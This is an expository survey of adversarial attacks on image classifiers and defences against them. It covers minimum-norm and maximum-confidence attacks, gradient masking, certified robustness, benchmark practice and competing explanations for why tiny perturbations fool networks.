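| Classifier and images | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
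| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not tested | 0.047 |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in 10 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A change about 500 times smaller than the photograph fooled GoogLeNet. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image for the network in the table, while the older method took more than 50 seconds. Comparing perturbation sizes in the ℓ2 norm puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because it limits the largest single change instead. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in ℓ∞, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

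### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues and looked for a better penalty. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_target, 0),

where Z_target is the score of the class the attacker wants and Z_other is the highest score among the remaining classes. These scores are the logits, the numbers a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The penalty is zero once the target class has the highest score, so making the classifier more confident in the wrong answer earns nothing.

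In the linear example, moving a distance t straight towards the boundary lowers the score from 5 to 5 − 5t, so the attacker minimises t² + c · max(5 − 5t, 0). If c is below 0.4, the best t is 2.5c, which is too short to reach the boundary. If c is 0.4 or more, the best t is exactly 1, the shortest distance to the boundary. With the cross-entropy loss as the penalty instead, c = 10 would give t = 1.54, well past the boundary, because that loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

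On a real network, a large c makes gradient descent follow whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, so it ends up farther from the original input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

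They also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping values to this range can disrupt the more complex versions of gradient descent, so they write each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which stays within the range for any v, and search over v instead. They start the search from several random points near the original image, in case one run gets stuck in a poor local minimum.

The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms need extra steps because they provide little useful gradient for gradient descent. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least, freeze it at its original value and repeat until the attack fails. For ℓ∞, penalising only the largest change makes the search alternate between two pixels, as first one and then the other has the largest change. They therefore penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are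 below it.

Their ℓ2 attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool. The average size was 1.36 instead of 2.11 on handwritten digits, 0.17 instead of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 instead of 0.91 on ImageNet. Their ℓ∞ attack could make Inception v3, a leading ImageNet classifier, give almost any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one step on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

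### How hidden gradients made a weak defence look strong

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence whose inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender first trains a network, dividing its logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by T, and deploys it without the division.

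Training compensates for the division by making the logits about T times larger. With T at 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. Without the division, logits this large give the top class a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss then rounds to zero, so attacks that follow the gradient make no progress. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a milder form of this problem in their PDF detector, whose score was nearly flat far from the boundary.

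Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits directly, so it still had usable gradients. It found an adversarial example for every image under all three norms. The defence increased the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, so attacks needed somewhat larger changes but still succeeded. When Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation between temperature and distance (−0.05). Higher temperatures had only made the older attacks fail more often. Dividing the logits by the temperature again was enough to make the method of Szegedy and colleagues work too.

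### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. Like the attack by Biggio and colleagues, it follows the gradient in small steps and moves the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region, which is called projection. In the ℓ∞ form, each step changes every entry by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projection then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε and keeps every entry between 0 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this form as a refinement of the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry's group made it standard in 2018. Many users start the search from random points to explore more of the allowed region.

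In the linear example with ε = 0.5 and steps of 0.2, the first two steps lower the score from 5 to 3.6 and then to 2.2. A third step would bring the total change in each entry to 0.6, so the projection cuts it back to 0.5. The score stops at 1.5, and the attack fails because the smallest successful change, 5/7, is larger than ε. With ε = 0.75, the score falls to −0.25 and the attack succeeds.

An attacker who wants the smallest change can run PGD repeatedly with different values of ε. Carlini and Wagner did this with Kurakin and colleagues' version and found it almost as good as their own ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could choose the easiest wrong class, Kurakin's version found smaller changes than theirs (0.0078 against 0.0092), although they write that their attacks found closer examples throughout. PGD is simple, which makes it easy to adapt to new defences. But the user has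 to choose a step size, and with the cross-entropy loss, PGD can fail for the same reason as the attacks on distilled networks.

### Minimum-norm attacks since 2019

Newer minimum-norm attacks are designed to match the accuracy of Carlini and Wagner's attack without the long search for c. Some move along the decision boundary towards the original image, while others run PGD with a budget that changes at every step.

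Like DeepFool, Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) approximates the nearest boundary as flat. It then finds the point on this flat boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The second point pulls the search back towards the original, which DeepFool does not do. In the parabola example, three steps from DeepFool's end point using only this second point lead to (0.85, 0.71), very close to the true nearest point. On a network, however, the flat approximation is only reliable near the current image, so FAB gives the second point less weight when the current image is close to the boundary, and always caps that weight.

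Each time FAB finds a misclassified image, it saves the image if it is the closest to the original so far. It then moves 10% of the way back towards the original and searches for the boundary again. At the end, it uses three more evaluations of the network to find where the line between the original and the best adversarial example crosses the boundary. FAB has no step size to tune. Croce and Hein also proved that multiplying all logits by a positive number does not change FAB's result, so inflated logits like those distillation produces should not affect it.

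An attack from 2019, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), instead runs PGD while adjusting the budget, but works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to all four norms. Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) alternates between two steps:

- **Adjust ε.** Until the attack finds an adversarial example, it sets ε by the linear rule: the size of the current perturbation plus the estimated distance still to go. After that, it lowers ε by a small percentage whenever the classifier gets the current image wrong and raises it whenever the classifier gets it right.
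- **Adjust δ.** The attack takes a gradient step that makes the wrong class more likely, then projects the perturbation back to size ε.

The percentage shrinks over time, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. In the linear example, the first step under ℓ2 would set ε to 5/5 = 1, which is the right answer. Both steps depend on the norm, because the linear rule uses the dual norm and each norm needs its own projection. The ℓ∞ projection limits the size of each entry to ε, the ℓ2 projection scales down the whole perturbation, and the ℓ0 projection keeps only the ε largest changes. The ℓ1 projection uses a separate algorithm.

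Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, most of them trained to resist attacks. Each attack could query the network about 1,000 times per run. The biggest gains were in ℓ1. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, FMN's median perturbation was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the Brendel and Bethge attack, which also follows the boundary, and 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ2, all the attacks found changes between 0.61 and 0.67 on that network. FMN did slightly worse than other attacks on a few networks, which Pintor and colleagues suggest may have noisy or flat gradients near the original image.

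The choice of settings made a large difference. On a robust digit classifier, the Brendel and Bethge attack changed a median of 8 pixels when the researchers picked the best settings for each image, and 152 when they used the same settings for every image. For FMN, the medians were 9 and 33. An evaluator who chose settings poorly could easily have concluded that the classifier was much more robust than it was.

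### When the attacker sees only labels

All these methods need gradients. Lowd and Meek's attacker saw only whether each email got through, and image classifiers can also face decision-based attacks, which use nothing but the label. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from an input that already has a wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. It then repeats three moves:

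- Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
- Take a small step towards the original.
- Query the classifier, and keep the new input only if the label is still wrong.

The input therefore moves along the boundary while getting closer to the original. Suppose the attacker in the linear example starts from (2, 4), which has the other label. Repeatedly halving the line between this point and the original, (2, 1), locates the boundary at (2, 2.25), 1.25 away from the original. Random sideways steps then gradually bring the point towards (1.4, 1.8), which is 1 away. Pintor and colleagues use the same halving method when they start FMN from a misclassified image, and it takes only ten queries.

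Random steps are much less efficient than following a gradient, because most of them point in unhelpful directions when an image has thousands of pixels. But an attack that uses random steps instead of gradients still works when the gradients are hidden.

### Upper bounds and certificates

All these attacks, like the method of Szegedy and colleagues, give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack can lower it but never raise it.

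A certificate gives a lower bound on the smallest change by proving that no perturbation below a certain size, the certified radius, can change the classifier's answer. One simple certificate uses the limits Szegedy and colleagues calculated for how much each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input. If the top class's lead over the next can shrink by at most L per unit of perturbation, a lead of g guarantees a radius of g/L. For AlexNet, the layer limits multiply to an L of about 790,000, so even a lead of 10 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.00001.

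Randomised smoothing gives more useful certificates for large networks. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every entry, and the network gives the same class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

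σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the most common answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 97.7% becomes 2.

The point (2, 1) is 1 away from the linear classifier's boundary. With σ = 0.5, this is two standard deviations, so 97.7% of the noisy copies keep their label and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This radius equals the true minimum because a flat boundary is the worst case covered by the proof. When the boundary is curved, the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

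The guarantee covers the combined answer, not the original network's answer to a single image. The defender has to run the network many times per image. These runs give only an estimate of p, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

### How researchers measure robustness today

Most researchers use a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein also introduced in 2020. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses, followed by FAB and the Square Attack. The Square Attack changes square patches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail at a single budget. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by this test and also records the result of any stronger attack.

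*AttackBench* (2024) points out that researchers kept reporting that their new attacks beat older ones, but their comparisons used different settings and numbers of queries. It gives every attack the same maximum number of queries and measures how close each one comes to the best result. It also found bugs that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all.

*AttackBench* measures how close an attack comes to the best known results by comparing areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. In the example of four images from the start of this section, suppose the smallest perturbations that any attack found are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Between budgets of 0 and 0.9, the area under the curve would be 0.675 if accuracy stayed at 75%. Together, these attacks reduce it to 0.4, a reduction of 0.275. An attack that finds 0.6 instead of 0.5 for the second image reduces it only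 to 0.425, a reduction of 0.25. Its optimality is the ratio of the two reductions, 0.25 / 0.275, or 91%. Because the comparison is with the best known results, even 100% would not prove that an attack had found the true minimum.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to assemble groups of minimum-norm attacks from a starting set of seven, including FMN, DDN and a minimum-norm version of the PGD variant in AutoAttack. Its algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would improve the group most per query. The paper builds the groups using 17 defended classifiers, then tests them on 13 others, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The table compares its largest groups, which use up to 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack.

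| Norm | Classifiers on which optimality was at least as high | Classifiers on which robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget was at least as low | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The optimality comparison favours the new groups, because Scionis and colleagues selected them for high optimality and had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten separate budgets. AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its usual ℓ∞ budget, the setting researchers use most, and averaged at most about 7,000 queries per image on each of the 13 classifiers. The clearest gain was in ℓ2, where the new attacks lowered one ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Three of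 FMN's four designers are among the paper's eight authors, so they were partly testing their own work.

Scionis and colleagues also show how much a ranking depends on the budget. When they varied ε under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet classifiers moved at least two. Only one pair changed order under ℓ∞ beyond the usual budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes must occur at smaller budgets. They propose ranking classifiers by the area under the whole curve instead. This avoids choosing one ε, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter for a particular use.

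Changing the norm matters even more. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Its robust accuracy was about 67% at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 8% at the usual ℓ1 budget. Its designers trained it on ℓ∞ attacks, and that protection did not carry over to attacks that concentrate their changes on fewer pixels.

Because attacks give upper bounds on the smallest change, a test with few queries can be enough to reject a defence. More queries can only lower a classifier's curve, so if a new defence is already below an older one after 4,000 queries, there is no need to continue. However, a defence that looks strong may only have defeated the attacks in the group. All seven attacks rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the results are not reliable for defences that hide gradients.

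### How robust are the best image classifiers?

The table shows the best results on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists as of April 2026, along with a strong recent result for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. All three classifiers were trained on adversarial examples.

| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
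| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Progress on this test seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026), which took its models from the leaderboard, counts 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers for this budget, none published after 2024. The leading CIFAR-100 classifier on RobustBench dates from 2023.

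AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy, as it did for the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry. This entry adds a filter to the leading network, and AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.3%, which would have put it first. A stronger attack, which replaced the filter's gradient with a usable approximation, lowered the figure to 73.1%, slightly below the leading network's 73.7%. The apparent improvement therefore came from making the attack harder to run.

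The ImageNet figure is for Swin-L, the strongest of the four classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. It comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it could be off by about three percentage points. Even so, Swin-L is a real improvement on Inception v3, which Carlini and Wagner fooled on every image they tried, with an average ℓ∞ change of about 1/255. Swin-L gets most images right even when the attacker can change each pixel by four times as much. But changes of less than 2% of the brightness range make it misclassify more than a fifth of the images it normally gets right.

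Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust classifiers label images as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make a pair of robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two suggested labels. Each classifier agreed with individual people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, which is no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched those same individual choices at least 85% of the time.

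## Why do such small changes work, and does an attacker need them to be small?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the input space that are too rare to find by randomly sampling around an image. This fits their finding that random noise does little harm, but it does not explain why every image they tried had such a pocket nearby. Other early explanations were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

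### Many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by w · δ, where w is the list of weights.

If each entry can change by at most ε, the attacker does best to follow the ℓ∞ rule from the previous section and change every entry by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

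ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by εmn. This change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Random changes mostly cancel instead of adding up. If the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, the typical change in the score would be ε‖w‖₂, or εm√n if all the weights had the same size m. With equal weights, the aligned perturbation would have 28 times the effect of the random one for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, and 388 times the effect for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

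To apply this to a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as linear near the input x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g · δ.

By the same reasoning as before, the perturbation that raises this most is

δ = ε sign(g),

and it raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient. In the toy spam filter, the gradient was (−0.27, 0.27), so with ε = 0.6 the method gives (−0.6, 0.6), the same change that got the email through.

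Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier and on maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Errors on altered images | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

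A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see. People can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either black or white. GoogLeNet mislabeled a photograph after each pixel was changed by only the size of its lowest bit.

The method was also fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits newly altered at each step. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As the linear argument predicts, training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The 17.9% applies only to this single-step attack. When the network made a mistake, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

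For a linear classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a constant b added to the score, the loss under the worst perturbation has an exact formula:

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

Training on this loss pushes the classifier to classify each example correctly by a margin of more than ε‖w‖₁. The paper's formula also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which gives that term the wrong sign when y is −1.

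### Are networks really that linear?

Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, so researchers can check whether an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a line from an image in the fast gradient sign direction crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is too strong, because a function with many pieces can still be almost linear if its slope changes little from one piece to the next.

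Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, provide evidence that the slope changes little over the distances that matter. They chose which wrong classes to target by applying the linear rule from the previous section only once, at the original image. Their attack fooled the network on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more, with about a fifth of the computation. Ranking classes by the slopes at the original image would not work so well if the slopes changed much along the way. However, networks are not exactly linear at this scale, since attacks that take many small steps succeed more often than the single-step method.

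The linear argument is also incomplete, because the total ε‖w‖₁ must exceed the original score to reverse the classification. If the classes differed strongly in every pixel, that score would also grow with the number of pixels, and tiny changes would not reverse it. Tiny changes succeed when a classifier relies on many weak signals, which raises the question of why classifiers do so.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

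A hypothetical classifier has to tell cats from dogs using 101 pixels. The first pixel is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Each of the other 100 is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of these noisy pixels is nearly useless by itself, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 97.7% of the time. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.2 toward the other animal's value. For a cat, the first pixel falls to 0.8 and still indicates a cat, but the average of the others falls from about 0.1 to about −0.1 and indicates a dog 97.7% of the time.

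Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real images contain many patterns like the second one. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is positive,

and robustly useful if

the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is also positive.

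A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can break that link with a small change to the input. Ordinary training leads a classifier to use any feature that predicts the label, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

They tested this idea with an experiment in four steps:

- Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as cat.
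- Alter the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
- Put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat".
- Train a new network on this set alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned nothing that helped it recognise real cats.

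In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image in a class the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would then apply that wrong label to ordinary images too. The network trained on these images still labeled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly. On Restricted ImageNet, which has a few broad classes of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the stricter one.

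This may also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images and finds useful non-robust features there too.

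Gabriel Goh objects that the perturbations might carry traces of robust features from the new class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. This explanation is less plausible for the stricter version, where the robust features point to the wrong answer.

They also built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. This result has held up less well. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the classifier got 42.2% of images right under changes of up to 3/255 per pixel, but only 2.0% under changes of up to 8/255. Adversarial training on the original images gave 83.2% and 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) interpreted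 such a gap as evidence that robust features alone are not enough to make a classifier robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the new classifier had again learned non-robust features, because the rebuilt images still contained them.

### Separating shared features from the quirks of one network

Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection in 2019. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this. Training on ordinary relabelled adversarial examples gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% for the two versions, while training on examples designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, which Ilyas and colleagues had said their results did not rule out.

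To find out how common these bugs are, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and showed each original and altered image to four others. They had trained these four in the same way as the first, but from different random starting weights. They concluded that the attack had altered features of the data if the four networks' average prediction changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes. They called the example an adversarial bug if the average prediction hardly changed. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images that changed the average prediction by less than a tenth of the usual difference between classes.

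| Largest change per pixel | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful attacks with the smallest budget exploited bugs, but almost none did at 8/255, the usual budget for testing defences. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change is therefore more likely to find a quirk of one network. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues' examples transferred much better after they enlarged the perturbations.

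The second row of the table shows a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It made bugs much rarer but did not make the features more robust. The average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features was 0.013 with or without this method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because reducing one left the other almost unchanged.

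The test treats whatever the networks have in common as a feature of the data, but networks of the same design might also share a quirk of that design. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a spectrum.

### Explanations from geometry

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that networks may be so sensitive to these features and quirks mainly because of superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features weakly so that their overlaps add up, just as many small input changes add up in the linear argument.

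Gorton and Lewis trained small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could not control superposition and found only indirect evidence that robust versions had less of it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

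Superposition is also compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features partly because they interfere most with other features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, which would make them less strange than they look.

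Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. By one measure of effective dimension, real images of a single class vary in about 10 dimensions, while an undefended network's set for that class varies in about 3,060. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

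If this is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks, though even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions. The correlation doesn't establish that either property causes the other, since adversarial training could produce both. Their simplified model also doesn't explain why such small changes work. Even in its most favourable case, the typical distance from a random point to the set is about 7 in the ℓ2 norm, while Carlini and Wagner needed changes of only 0.17 on CIFAR-10.

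*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) proposes that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the thin region that contains natural images, then makes shallow dents in the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. If so, the shortest way across the boundary leads away from natural images, which would explain why perturbations are tiny and look like noise rather than the new class.

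### Why an attacker would go past the boundary

All of these explanations concern small changes, but an attacker may have no reason to keep a change as small as possible. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples "should be minimally perturbed". They trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who set out to study the stability of networks, not their security. An attacker should instead make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, within whatever limit the task sets.

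Biggio and Roli call this a maximum-confidence attack, and the 2013 gradient attack on PDF detectors is an example. With more than two classes, the attacker maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows the advantage of a larger change. Its score was 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 3, and the starting point (2, 1) scored 5. The smallest ℓ2 change has size 1 and ends on the boundary at (1.4, 1.8). An attacker allowed a change of size 2 can continue in the same direction to (0.8, 2.6), which scores −5. If the real system adds 4 instead of 3, the boundary point scores 1 and the attack fails, but the farther point scores −4 and still works.

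Biggio and Roli found a similar advantage when they attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot called iCub. One version of the system rejected any image whose internal features were far from those of the training images. This defence worked only against small perturbations, because larger ones made the internal features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's target class, even though the picture still did not look like that object. Biggio and Roli add that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences against minimally perturbed examples.

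They also argue that minimum-norm attacks can only provide guarantees against an average level of perturbation. This is true if a researcher reports only the average. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools one classifier is 0.5 for every image, while for another it is 0.1 for half the images and 0.9 for the rest. Both average 0.5, but if perturbations are limited to 0.4, the first classifier gets every image right and the second only half. The full list of distances would show this difference, but not how confident the mistakes are or how well they transfer. Maximum-confidence attacks have an advantage on both.

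### Who has to keep a change imperceptible?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice. They distinguished five kinds of limit on the attacker and looked for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an indistinguishable change | none found |
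| A given input with any change that preserves its content | a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | a banned person in disguise, passing face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input with the required content | spam that must advertise something, or malware that must run |
| Any input at all | a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

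The pirate's viewers will put up with odd cropping or a border around the picture, and the spammer can write a new email from scratch. Someone who registers fake users on a recommender has even less to preserve, since there is no original record. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that a subtler attack is often more useful, for example because it takes longer to detect. But an attacker who prefers a subtle attack can still try a more obvious one if it fails.

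They then examined the scenarios that papers on defences gave as motivation. The most common was a self-driving car misreading a stop sign with tiny alterations. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could instead cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs sometimes blow down.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is a large change in any of the usual norms, and two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look very different. More than fifty papers had nevertheless used roughly the same rules, which gave the attacker a random starting image and a norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older security research from this criticism, including work on spam that gave a realistic reason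 for counting changed words.

A defence designed for small changes can make other attacks easier. The simplest attack is to submit unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 5.9% to 12.2%, so this attack would succeed about twice as often.

### What the smallest change can tell a defender

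Ian Goodfellow was one of the authors of the 2018 paper but disagreed with part of it. He argued that the error rate on ordinary images is not enough to judge security, because attackers look for mistakes that are easy to find, repeat and transfer. A defender should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. In the same experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%. If a share p of inputs came from such an attacker, the two classifiers would be equally accurate when

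94.1 − 93.4p = 87.8 − 26.2p,

which gives p = 9.4%. The defence would be worth its cost above that share and harmful below it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. Both figures assume that attackers stay within the norm limit and use the attack in the test, so a stronger attack would change them.

Goodfellow also defended small perturbations as a subject for basic research. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, needs changes small enough to leave the visible object intact. A norm limit also lets researchers assume that a slightly altered cat is still a cat without asking anyone to label it. Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended the norm-limited problem as a toy problem and hoped that its solutions would work more widely, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of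 attack.

Biggio and Roli agree that minimally perturbed examples are suitable for measuring a model's sensitivity. If a tiny change fools a classifier, an attacker who can make larger changes can also succeed, provided they know enough about the model and can control the input precisely. But a classifier isn't necessarily secure just because fooling it takes a large change in a given norm, since it may still be easy to fool in other ways.

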